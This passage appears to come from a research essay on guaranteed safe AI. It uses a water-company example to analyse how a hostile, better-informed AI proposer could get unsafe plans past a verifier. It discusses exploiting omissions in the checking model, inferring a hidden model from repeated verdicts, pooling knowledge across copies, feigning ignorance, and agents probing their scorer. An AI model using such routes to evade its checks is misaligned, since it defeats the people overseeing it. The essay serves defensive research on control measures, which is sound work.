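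Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that people shouldn't fully automate world modelling, because that would expose them to the mistakes or hidden aims of the system doing it. She wants narrow AI systems that are highly skilled in the modelling language to help human experts write the models. These systems might draft part of a model, suggest edits, or look for consequences of the model that would surprise the experts and so reveal a gap. Ideally, people could still audit the whole model. AI systems could also search the scientific literature for hypotheses to reason over, along the lines of Bengio's work.

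This answer largely deals with deliberate omission, since an assistant that knows only the modelling language doesn't know about the leak and presumably has no motive to leave it out. But that also means it can't add the leak to the model. Narrow assistants make the experts faster and more careful without telling them what the proposer knows, so they avoid the circularity but leave much of the proposer's knowledge advantage in place. A broader assistant could contribute more, but the company would have more reason to distrust it.

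Human audit has a similar limit, because people can audit only what they can read. Skalse, a lead author on the paper that defined guaranteed safe AI, has written that developers would probably have to allow some uninterpretable components to stay competitive, at least in some domains. A readable program that does the job may not exist, or may be infeasibly hard to find even with help from powerful AI systems. Skalse thinks some black-box components might be acceptable, depending on how people use the system. An auditor can test such a component on known cases but can't read through it to find what is missing.

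Ammann's approach works best for knowledge that exists somewhere outside the proposer. Engineers have written about pressure surges for more than a century, so an assistant that searched the literature could well suggest adding them to the model. The literature won't mention the cracked main, but the repair crew knows about it, and the company can ask them.

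## Checking models that allow for what they do not know

The company can ask its crews only about leaks they have found. To account for leaks that nobody has found, the checking model can allow for every amount of water the town might lose, rather than predict a single amount, and the verifier can approve only plans that are safe in all of those cases.

### Why a sound model makes extra knowledge harmless

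A model is a sound overapproximation if the outcomes it allows for a plan always include what really happens, though they may include much else. For a plan p, let R(p) be the outcomes that can really follow, M(p) the outcomes the model allows, and S the outcomes the safety specification accepts. A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B.

1. R(p) ⊆ M(p), because the model is sound.
2. M(p) ⊆ S, because the verifier approved the plan.
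3. Therefore R(p) ⊆ S, so the plan is safe in reality.

None of this depends on who proposed the plan, what they knew or why they chose it. If the model is sound for every plan the proposer can submit, the check makes no false approvals, and the first premise of the argument for failure is false.

Suppose the company's engineers don't know whether a main is leaking, but are sure that no leak exceeds 20 cubic metres an hour. They give the model a leak of anywhere from 0 to 20. The town draws between 20 and 40, so the modelled tank loses between 20 and 60 cubic metres in every hour without pumping. It can lose 300 before it reaches the fire reserve, so the verifier approves a stop of up to five hours. It rejects the seven-hour stop, which could leave only 80 cubic metres in the tank.

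The real leak is 15 cubic metres an hour, so a five-hour stop leaves at least 225. The proposer still knows the size of the leak, which is still missing from the model, but that knowledge no longer results in an unsafe plan passing the check. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this point, that a guarantee needs true statements but not exact ones. In formal methods terms, the model has to be sound, but it needn't be complete, so not everything true has to follow from it.

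Soundness also holds over long plans. Small errors in an ordinary model can add up, so its safe horizon may be short, but a model that covers every step covers the whole plan. Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction roughly as a model that allows a move between the matching descriptions whenever the real system can move from one state to another. After one hour without pumping, the company's model allows any level from 440 to 480 cubic metres, and after five hours any level from 200 to 400. The range becomes five times as wide, but the real level stays inside it. Over a long plan, a sound model's predictions therefore become less precise but remain correct, and the verifier rejects more plans.

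The most extreme specification has to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues put it at level 5, the top of their scale. It needs no world model, but no pump schedule could meet it, because in some possible world the tank has a hole.

### Odds, open quantities and sets of distributions

The protection depends on how the model represents what it leaves unknown. Modellers usually assign probabilities. If one night in 20 has a leak of 15 cubic metres an hour, and the company accepts a 5 per cent chance of cutting into the reserve, the seven-hour stop passes the check every night. But a proposer that knows when there is a leak can submit short stops on the other 19 nights and the seven-hour stop on the night with the leak. If demand is heavy that night, the plan is certain to fail, even though the one-in-20 figure was correct given what the company knew.

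A nondeterministic model specifies a set of values the quantity could take, without assigning them probabilities, as the engineers did with their interval. The plan has to be acceptable at every value in the set, so knowing the real one doesn't help a proposer that wants a false approval. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. A modeller can instead specify a class of ways each person might behave, and the verifier checks the plan against all of them.

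A set of probability distributions can represent both known odds and unknowns that have no assigned probability. Suppose the pump fails to restart one time in 1,000, whatever the size of the leak. The model can keep those odds and leave the size of the leak unspecified. Each possible size then gives its own distribution over outcomes, and the plan has to meet the specification under every one. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* recommends infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of such sets, which calculates the expected result under the least favourable distribution. The post compares this with finance, where a standard formula can price options, but an analyst must also allow for a crash to which nobody can assign a probability.

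An informed proposer can still exploit any odds that remain in the model. If it can tell from the motor's vibration which night the pump will fail, odds of one in 1,000 give no protection on that night. The model's set of probability distributions has to include the one the proposer would assign given what it knows. Modellers should assign odds only where they are confident that the proposer can't predict better than they can, and leave the other probabilities unspecified.

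A set of models can't allow for every possibility, though. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan points out that a useful policy can't be expected to survive the literal worst case of thermodynamics, such as all the air in the pump house rushing into one corner. As the commenter describes it, the hope is to find sets wide enough that at least one model reveals whatever a hostile proposer is trying to slip past the check, but narrow enough that some useful plans still pass. The commenter thinks that finding such sets is much of the work, that a toy example should be possible if the idea is sound, and that Dalrymple agreed. About two years after *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* appeared, one of its authors wrote that his main concern was the complete lack of prototypes.

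### A cautious bound over rival theories

The engineers had to decide for themselves that no leak exceeds 20 cubic metres an hour. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses evidence to decide which possibilities the check must take seriously. It describes a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. But the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct member's, so a plan that satisfies the most pessimistic member is safe enough. The method also drops theories that the evidence has made implausible, since otherwise one member with such a theory could block every plan.

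The method starts with a list of theories and gives each one a prior probability, which Bayes' rule then updates as observations arrive. It ranks the theories by their updated probabilities. A theory stays in play if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The proposition is that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every plan,

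true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory still in play.

Suppose the company starts with three equally likely theories. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167, and the company chooses 0.015. After some weeks of readings, the position is as follows.

| Theory | Probability given the readings | Chance that a seven-hour stop uses part of the reserve | Chance that a five-hour stop does |
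|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.90 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Small leak | 0.08 | 20% | 1% |
| Cracked main | 0.02 | 90% | 4% |
| Weighted average | – | 4.3% | 0.25% |
| Cautious bound | – | 90% | 4% |

With a limit of 5 per cent, a check that uses the average would approve both stops. The cautious check still includes the possibility of a cracked main, because 0.02 is more than 0.015 × 1, so it rejects the seven-hour stop and approves only the five-hour one.

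The proof depends on the true theory being unlikely ever to lose most of its probability. The reciprocal of that probability starts at 3 when the prior is 1/3, and on average it never rises as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could make a profit on average by buying the share and selling it at that point, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. So with probability at least 95 per cent, the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior, which is 0.0167 for a prior of 1/3. Because the probabilities of all the theories add up to 1, a theory that stays above α always remains under consideration.

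A simpler version applies when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm and uses the theory with the largest product. For the seven-hour stop, the products are 0.009, 0.016 and 0.018, so it again uses the cracked-main theory. The bound holds permanently after enough observations, but the proposition doesn't specify how many are needed. A proposer that changes its plans from night to night also breaks the assumption of independent draws.

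The main version works better against an informed proposer. Its 5 per cent chance of failure covers all plans and all nights together, so a proposer can't raise it by searching through more plans, as it could if the error rate applied to each plan separately. The proposer can still exploit chance within a theory. If the 4 per cent for the five-hour stop represents evenings when a football final increases demand, a proposer that reads the fixture list can wait for such an evening.

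Choosing α is also difficult. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and the check would have to consider almost any theory. Bengio and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes when a payout is too high. The agent had up to 25 turns and considered 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts. Over 10,000 games, a check with α close to 0 rejected nearly every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it did about as well as a check that used the average. To be 95 per cent sure of the bound with 1,024 theories, α has to be below about 0.00005, which is close to the values at which the check rejects nearly every action.

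A critic in the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues asked how anyone could act while being conservative over a million models. The defender replied that many models can agree on what matters. If a building is picked at random somewhere on earth, any particular floor plan may have less than a one in a million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. This reply works if the plan's safety depends on something the models agree on, like the door, but the safety of a seven-hour stop depends on the details of the pipes, where the theories disagree.

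Tampering can also make the data favor a false theory of harm. One theory may correctly define harm as the tank running low, while another defines it as the gauge recording a low level. While the gauge works, the two fit the data equally well, and a small enough α keeps both under consideration. But if a plan jams the gauge, the data will fit the recording theory better and count against the true one. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that a system could try to avoid the first instance of tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as a harm.

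All of this assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a set of notes on the bound, calls this assumption and the need for a countable list "the frontier". If none of the company's theories includes pressure surges, even the most pessimistic one may underestimate the risk of a plan that causes them. Bengio and colleagues hope that partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. They also expect a neural network to estimate the probabilities in practice. They ask how to ensure that the proposing agent hasn't "learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". A proposer that found one could get an unsafe plan approved even if the true theory was on the list.

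### Whether the model must know every software flaw

Computers are a harder case than water tanks, because a harmful input can look almost the same as a harmless one. The commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* who asked whether the world model must include every zero-day suggested that a simple, conservative model might instead return "maybe a zero-day" whenever a plan did anything the model didn't explicitly cover.

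Another commenter replied that this was closer to the idea. During training, developers would reject and penalise any action unless the world model could rule out, with high confidence, that the action exploited an unknown flaw. The proposer should then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. On this view, the world model only needs to describe behaviour that is certainly harmless, not any of the flaws.

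The first commenter had assumed that somebody would have to prove the whole system free of flaws, but accepted that a proof about one action seems easier. To approve a plan that opens a file, the verifier only has to show that opening it can't trigger a flaw, even if the system has flaws elsewhere. The commenter would still be surprised to see such a guarantee soon for AI actions that do useful work. The second commenter agreed that it was unclear whether actions with this guarantee could be useful, since a system that does nothing can also be safe.

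The critic in the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues thinks conservatism helps very little here. Unless the model can distinguish code that exploits a flaw from code that doesn't, it will block all code, and the critic thinks making this distinction probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the proposer has.

This seems too pessimistic about code that the proposer writes itself. The proposer can attach a proof that its program never touches memory outside its own area, and a much weaker verifier can check that proof. But the program has to run on an operating system and a processor. If nobody has verified those, the model has to either assume that their commands work as the manual describes or reject every plan. A proposer that has found a flaw in one of the commands can then exploit it in a plan that looks ordinary. AI systems have found previously unknown flaws in widely used software,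 so years of trouble-free use are weaker evidence than they were that a proposer can't exploit a command.

### When the truth lies outside the set

A proof inside the model can't establish that a command follows its manual or that no leak exceeds 20 cubic metres an hour, because both are claims about the world. If the model is sound, the proposer's extra knowledge poses no danger, but somebody has to know that the model is sound, and the proposer may know that it isn't.

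A conservative model is still harder for the proposer to exploit. The proposer can use any error in an ordinary model that makes a plan look safer than it is, but with a conservative model it needs a case in which the truth lies outside the whole set. If the truth is only slightly outside the set, the damage may also be small. For example, if the leak is 21 cubic metres an hour, a five-hour stop on a night of heavy demand leaves 195 cubic metres in the tank instead of 200.

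Omitting a variable is more serious than being unsure of its value, because the model has no interval to widen. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* concedes that its methods don't solve the problem of unknown unknowns, the facts that people never consider, although they help with known unknowns to which nobody can assign a probability.

A model can still be sound if it leaves some things out, however. If the company relies on the outlet pipe's limit of 90 cubic metres an hour, the model can omit pressure surges and still protect the reserve, because the limit holds however many mains burst. The model has to include every route by which water can leave the tank, but not every cause of a low tank. If the engineers have forgotten the drain valve at the base of the tank, the guarantee is false even though the outlet pipe's limit holds. Routes are usually much easier to list than causes, which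 is a good reason to place such limits as close as possible to what they protect.

The company can also require plans to stay within familiar conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for models based on physics, where the specification would require the system to stay within conditions in which physicists know their theories to be accurate. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* similarly argues that the model needs no advanced physics, because the check would stop an AI system from interfering with experiments at the particle-physics laboratory CERN. For the water company, a rule that the pump must never start faster than it has in the past would prevent many surges, even if nobody there had heard of surges. But the engineers have to think to include starting speed in the list of conditions. A proposer that knows more might meet every listed condition and close two valves at the same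 moment, which nobody had thought to forbid.

Deriving the model from basic physics would rely less on what engineers can imagine, but it is a long way off. According to the post, we would need to model only quantum chemistry and everything above it. A commenter with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation objects to the word "only", because such simulations can't yet reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor, and simulating a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A runtime monitor offers a second defence if the truth lies outside the model's set of possibilities.

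### The useful plans that caution rejects

By allowing for a leak, the company loses two hours of the nightly stop every night, even when there is no leak. In other cases the loss can be much greater. Ammann's virus-entry check would already exclude some gene therapies. She wants to extend it to DNA sequences that people can make with laboratory equipment, and grants that a test of what binds to human cells would also catch many useful sequences, including drugs. She therefore suggests building a store of antibodies that can neutralise each possible threat, and refusing to make a sequence only if no antibody can work against it.

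That would recover many useful products, but it replaces the claim that something can't enter a cell with the claim that doctors could stop it if it did. The second claim requires far more knowledge of biology to establish. Each such refinement makes some prediction necessary again, which restores some of the proposer's advantage.

Part of this drawback is unavoidable in principle. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers a system that may answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan call the system accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They prove that an accurate and trusted system must fail on some problems, including planning problems, that people can solve with a short proof.

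The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Imagine a program that asks the system whether the program itself will run forever. If the system answers yes, the program stops, and otherwise it runs forever. An accurate system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. It can't answer no either, because the program would then run forever. So it has to abstain, and the program runs forever. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can follow this reasoning and learn the answer that the system can't give. To turn this into a planning problem, let each state of the program be a position, each step a move, and stopping the goal. The correct answer is that no plan reaches the goal. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that always finish running, in which a plan does exist and people can find it.

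The problem remains when the system gives probabilities instead of definite answers. A system that always finishes must still abstain on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, even if the system's stated probabilities are allowed to be wrong by up to 0.25. Teaching the system the answer to one such puzzle doesn't help, because someone can construct a new puzzle about the improved system.

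These puzzles are contrived, and a water company would probably never meet one. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem rules out a checker that approves every plan people could prove safe, but losing plans to wide intervals is a much larger problem in practice.

That cost also gives the company a reason to narrow its intervals. After ten years in which no crew has found a leak above 10 cubic metres an hour, a manager may well ask why the model still allows for 20. With a limit of 10, the tank in the model can lose at most 50 cubic metres an hour, so the verifier approves a six-hour stop. On a night of heavy demand with a leak of 15, that stop leaves 170 cubic metres in the tank.

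## Keeping the checking model's contents from the proposer

The manager's narrower interval helps a hostile proposer only if the proposer finds out about it. A proposer that knows about the leak of 15 cubic metres an hour knows that a six-hour stop could use part of the fire reserve, but it may not know whether the check would approve that stop. So the company could keep the checking model secret as a defence against premise 2 of the argument for failure, that the proposer can tell which unsafe plans the check approves.

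Withholding the checking model's contents makes the result of the check harder for the proposer to predict, but it doesn't change what the proposer knows about the world. If the proposer has read the repair crew's messages, it still knows about the leak.

Withholding the model's contents therefore works best against proposers that know nothing beyond the model. Planners were able to exploit learned models because they could run them any number of times, and Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could even read the predicting network's memory. Without the model, such a planner has nothing to search. A proposer that knows about the leak doesn't need to search the model, because a good guess about its contents is enough.

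### What the company can withhold

The company can withhold the checking model's rules, its numbers and the data behind them. A proposer that has these can run the check itself on a million drafts and submit an unsafe one that passes. The main benefit of withholding them may be that the proposer can then test a guess only by submitting a plan, so it gets few attempts and the company sees each one.

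The company can also withhold verdicts, but the proposer may still infer them. If it submits a six-hour stop and the pump then stops for six hours, the plan evidently passed. To prevent this inference, the company would have to keep the tank readings from the proposer or start a fresh copy of it every night with no record of earlier nights. Either measure also removes information the proposer needs to write good schedules.

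Finally, the company can conceal that it checks plans at all. A hostile proposer would then have no reason to shape its plans to pass, and might submit a ten-hour stop from which the company could learn a lot about its aims. But a system trained on public writing has probably read about guaranteed safe AI and may suspect a check anyway. Disclosing one check and saying nothing about a second is more realistic.

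A proposer might also look for what the company withholds. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research non-profit METR concluded that AI agents involved in a hacking incident seemed to want to learn how their scorer worked.

### From certainty to a good guess

Suppose the company hides the checking model's contents well, so the proposer has to guess which unsafe plan is most likely to pass. If each guess has a 30 per cent chance of being falsely approved, three independent attempts will produce at least one false approval with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

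The table compares this proposer with one that has the checking model's contents and with a blind one that picks at random from the approved plans, one in 10,000 of which is a false approval. The comparison assumes that the checking model wrongly approves at least one plan.

| Proposer | One attempt | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the real effects and the model's contents | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
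| Knows the real effects and guesses the verdict | 30% | 66% |
| Picks approved plans at random | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Withholding the model's contents has usefully cut the risk of a single attempt to less than a third of what it was, but the risk is still 3,000 times the blind rate. Secrecy lowers the risk towards the guess rate, not the blind rate, so a company that finds one false approval in 10,000 randomly chosen plans and then hides its model can't claim a risk of 0.01 per cent.

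The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a company would find it hard to measure its own figure. It could ask the proposer to predict the verdicts on some sample plans, but the proposer could predict badly on purpose to seem ignorant. Testing a different AI system with similar knowledge would avoid this problem, if the company had one it trusted.

The three attempts are independent only if they rely on different errors. If all three rely on the model leaving out the leak, they pass or fail together, and the chance stays close to 30 per cent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same effect for someone who applies for a loan at several banks whose models make similar mistakes, which gives the applicant something closer to one try than several.

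Unlike the applicant, the proposer can change its approach after a rejection, for example by trying a plan that relies on pressure surges instead of the leak. If it could try ten unrelated possible gaps, each with a 0.3 chance of existing in the model, it would succeed 97 per cent of the time. The company could prevent this by suspending the proposer after its first rejected plan, but most plans are rejected for asking for slightly too much, which an honest proposer would often do.

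### Why a hidden model can be guessed

A checking model is easier to guess than a random password because it is supposed to describe the world. Most of its contents follow from facts that the proposer knows at least as well as the modellers do, so the proposer only has to guess where the model departs from those facts.

The proposer can easily guess some of the places where the model departs from the world. A model that auditors approved last month won't include a water main that cracked this afternoon. The modellers probably relied on standard textbooks and public data, which the proposer has read too. And if the proposer alone has discovered that a drug damages the liver when taken with a common painkiller, it can be almost certain that no rule in the model covers this. So the guess rate tends to be highest where the proposer's knowledge advantage is greatest.

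Secrecy is more useful for choices that the facts don't settle. The proposer can't work out from hydraulics whether the manager set the leak limit at 10 or 20 cubic metres an hour. A conservative model contains many such choices, so hiding it probably helps more than hiding a model that gives a single best estimate for everything.

The checking model's contents are also easier to guess when AI systems help write it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as probabilistic programs. A proposer trained on much the same data could write its own version of such a program, which might have the same omissions, and use it to predict what the real one leaves out. How well this works depends on how often separately developed AI systems make the same mistakes.

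Language models often make the same mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

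These percentages cover only the cases in which both models were wrong, so they are not guess rates. The proposer also needs to know how often the checking model is wrong. Some of the agreement may come from answering habits, which wouldn't help a proposer predict a model of a water tank. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, but this pattern depended on one small model.

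Forecasts avoid the problem of answer letters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions about world events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". Shared training data is one likely cause, though the study can't separate its effect from those of similar designs and similar training on human feedback.

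The correlation probably overstates how many false beliefs the models share, because forecasters can also be wrong together about things nobody could have predicted. Two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every question have perfectly correlated errors but no false belief in common. The models were from the 2024 generation, and newer ones may well be more alike if Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy continues to hold. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied language-model agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. It leaves open whether this is true in other fields.

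People who write models separately can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs for the same task would fail on different inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a task. The paper also cites a recent test of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

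None of these studies measured how well an AI system can predict the errors of a hidden world model. But their results make it unsafe to assume that the errors are unpredictable just because a different company or team built the model.

### What repeated verdicts reveal

Even without shared training, a proposer can infer what the checking model contains by seeing which plans it approves. Under the manager's new limit, the model allows for a loss of 50 cubic metres an hour from the tank. It approves a six-hour stop, which would leave exactly 200 cubic metres, and rejects a seven-hour one. From these two decisions, a proposer that knows the size of the tank can calculate that the model allows for a loss of between 43 and 50 cubic metres an hour. Since it knows that the real loss can reach 55, it can tell that the model underestimates the loss.

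The approval alone would have been enough to show the proposer that the plan passes. If the check passed a six-hour stop on a quiet night, when the stop did no harm, the proposer can submit the same plan on a night of heavy demand and be sure it will pass. The proposer's guess rate for that plan is 1 until somebody changes the model or its inputs.

Detailed feedback reveals more of the checking model's contents. If the verifier also reports that the tank would fall to 200 cubic metres, the proposer can divide the loss of 300 by six hours and get the exact figure of 50.

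Statisticians have studied a closely related problem. A researcher who repeatedly tests ideas on the same data, choosing each new idea based on earlier results, may end up with one that fits the data but is false in general. Something similar happens in machine-learning competitions, where entrants use their scores on a hidden test set to adjust their next submissions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points to Kaggle competitions, where scores on the reused test set often turn out to be inflated once the organisers score the final entries on fresh data.

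A short counting argument in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows how fast verdicts can use up a secret. Applied to the company, it goes as follows. Suppose that before the first verdict, no unsafe plan has more than a one in 10,000 chance of passing, given everything the proposer knows. A series of k yes-or-no verdicts can come out in 2^k ways, and the proposer may choose a different next plan for each. The chance that this next plan is a false approval is therefore at most

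2^k × 0.0001.

After ten verdicts the limit is about 10 per cent, and after fourteen it exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. The limit assumes the worst case, in which the proposer uses every verdict perfectly, but the starting figure of one in 10,000 is optimistic. If the proposer's best guess already succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the limit exceeds 100 per cent after two verdicts, since 4 × 0.3 is 1.2.

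By the same argument, the company could slow the loss by limiting how many rejections each checking model gives. The proposer learns the most from rare verdicts, so Dwork and colleagues propose a method that stops answering after a fixed number of failed tests. Suppose the company replaces its checking model at the second rejection. After 100 verdicts, a model still in use has rejected at most one plan, which can happen in only 101 ways. If the chance of a false approval started at one in 10,000, as before, the chance that the next plan is one is then at most about 1 per cent. The company would need a supply of new models, though, and a replacement with the same errors as the old one would not help.

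Adding noise to the answers also helps. If someone asks for averages over a hidden data set and gets exact answers, the number of questions the set can safely support grows only in proportion to its size. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding a small random error to every answer makes this number grow roughly with the square of the size. The noise keeps any single data point from having much effect on the answers, so the questioner learns about the population but not the quirks of the sample.

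The company could blur the predicted tank level in this way. It has less freedom to alter the verdicts, because it can safely turn an approval into a rejection but not the reverse. It also loses a good plan with each false rejection.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) limits the feedback instead. Its leaderboard releases a new score only when an entry clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. The same increase raises the guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter. In a simulation where an entrant tried to distort the scores, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

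However, they found little overfitting in the real submissions to one Kaggle competition, where the two leaderboards hardly differed. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), image-recognition test sets stay reliable for longer than the theory predicts because the submitted models are so alike. So ordinary use seems to reveal much less about a test set than the worst case allows. The simulated attack is a better guide to how much a proposer could learn if it were trying to get a false approval.

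Several proposers can also pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed to keep Blum and Hardt's leaderboard accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. A company that runs 50 copies of a proposer should likewise count verdicts across all the copies, unless it is sure they can't communicate.

Earlier work proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² such questions from n data points if the questioner can base each question on earlier answers. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, objected that the questioner in these proofs had an unfair advantage, because it also chose the population and so knew the truth that the method was trying to estimate. Most researchers lack this knowledge, but a proposer with a knowledge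 advantage has it. Nissim and colleagues then proved that the limit still holds without the advantage, under stronger cryptographic assumptions. Even a questioner that starts out knowing no more than the checker can therefore ask enough questions to make the answers from a hidden data set inaccurate.

The numbers in these theorems don't apply exactly to a checking model. The theorems concern random samples, whereas the gaps in a model of the water supply depend on what engineers knew and thought important. Such gaps are probably easier to guess than the quirks of a random sample.

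### Secrets that last longer

Competition organisers keep their final test set useful by scoring entries on it only once. Kaggle divides its hidden data in two, scoring entries on one part throughout the competition and on the other for the final ranking. Entrants can adapt to the first part but get no feedback from the second until the competition is over.

The company could do the same with a reserve model, which it never uses to train the proposer or to check its everyday submissions. A plan that passes the working model would also have to pass the reserve model before anyone carried it out. Suppose the proposer knows the working model completely but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a bad plan past the reserve model. Adding the reserve model then reduces the chance of a false approval from almost 100 per cent to 30 per cent. If the company hides both models and the proposer has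 a 30 per cent chance of getting a bad plan past each, its chance of getting past both is 9 per cent if the models' errors are independent and 30 per cent if they are identical.

The reserve model is therefore worth much more if it makes different errors. Training the same kind of model again is not enough. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one language model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Monoculture Robust Learning* finds that running the same training method again on the same sample does little to reduce the errors that models share, and that reducing them takes more data. The company would do better to have a different team build the reserve model from different measurements, such as the flow in each main instead of the level in the tank.

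A reserve model is useful even if no proposer is hostile. When it rejects a plan that the working model approved, at least one of the two must be wrong about something or too cautious, and the engineers can find out which. But each time a proposer learns that such a plan didn't go ahead, it can infer something about the reserve model. So the company should use the reserve model sparingly, perhaps only for plans that could do irreversible damage.

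Randomised checks work without hiding the checking model from the proposer. Suppose the repair crews can inspect one main in ten each afternoon, and the company allows a long stop only if they find no crack. If the crews follow a published rota, a hostile proposer can wait for a day when the cracked main isn't due for inspection. If they choose at random after the proposer has submitted its plan, they find the crack one time in ten, however much the proposer knows. Over ten attempts, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Inspecting every main every day would be better still, so random checks make sense mostly when each check is expensive.

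### What secrecy costs

Cryptographers have long distrusted security that depends on hiding a design. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. Soldiers who lose a short, random key can replace it in minutes, but replacing a design takes years, and its owners may not know that the enemy has it.

A checking model is much more like a design than a key, so relying on a hidden model violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Choosing at random which main to inspect satisfies the principle, because the next choice is unpredictable even if everyone knows the procedure. A sound overapproximation also satisfies it, because the company could publish the model and the check would still make no false approvals. Secrecy matters only if the model may be unsound, and then the company is relying on the proposer not to guess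 how it is unsound. Secrecy is a reasonable extra precaution, but it can't support a proof, because nobody can prove how well the proposer guesses.

Hiding the model also makes it harder for people to find its errors. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists openness among the approach's advantages, because the public can help decide what counts as safe and parties who don't trust one another can each check the guarantee. An engineer in the next town may know about a drain valve that the model omits, but she can't point out the omission if she has never seen the model.

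The post mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as a way to give assurance without disclosing sensitive information. The company could use one to convince the town council that a schedule meets the specification in a hidden model. But the council still wouldn't know whether the hidden model includes leaks, which is what most needs auditing.

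Confidential auditors are a better compromise. The company could show the model to a dozen outside engineers who agree not to publish it. Each additional auditor raises the chance that somebody finds the missing valve, but also the chance that the contents reach the proposer. If the model has many undiscovered errors, auditing it is probably more useful than keeping it secret, because secrecy only makes an error harder to find, while a correction removes it for every proposer.

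Secrecy also deprives the company of good plans, because a proposer that doesn't know the limits can't write the best schedule within them. An honest proposer that knows no main is leaking might submit a seven-hour stop. The stop would be safe, but the model allows for a leak and rejects it. If the company accepts only one submission a night, the pump runs all night and saves nothing. If it allows more attempts, the proposer soon arrives at six hours and has learned where the limit is, so ordinary, useful work reveals much of what the company was trying to hide.

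Hiding the checking model also keeps an honest proposer from correcting it. The proposer might report the leak anyway, but it wouldn't know that the model omits pressure surges, so it would have no particular reason to mention them.

Some designs can't hide the checking model from the proposer. If the proposer must attach a proof certificate to its plan, it needs the proof's premises, which are the contents of the checking model. The company could have a separate system write the proof, but that system would have to find a proof for a plan it didn't write.

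Other designs use the model to train the planner. A controller that learns in simulation, as Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot did, gets feedback on every move it tries. Even if its developers never show it the code, millions of trials can teach it how the simulation behaves, including where the simulation is wrong. Developers reveal the checking model's contents in the same way when they train a proposer against it and penalise every plan that the check rejects. They can still keep a reserve model out of the training, but they can no longer assume that the proposer doesn't know what is in the model it trained against.

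## Limiting the proposer's choices and monitoring what follows

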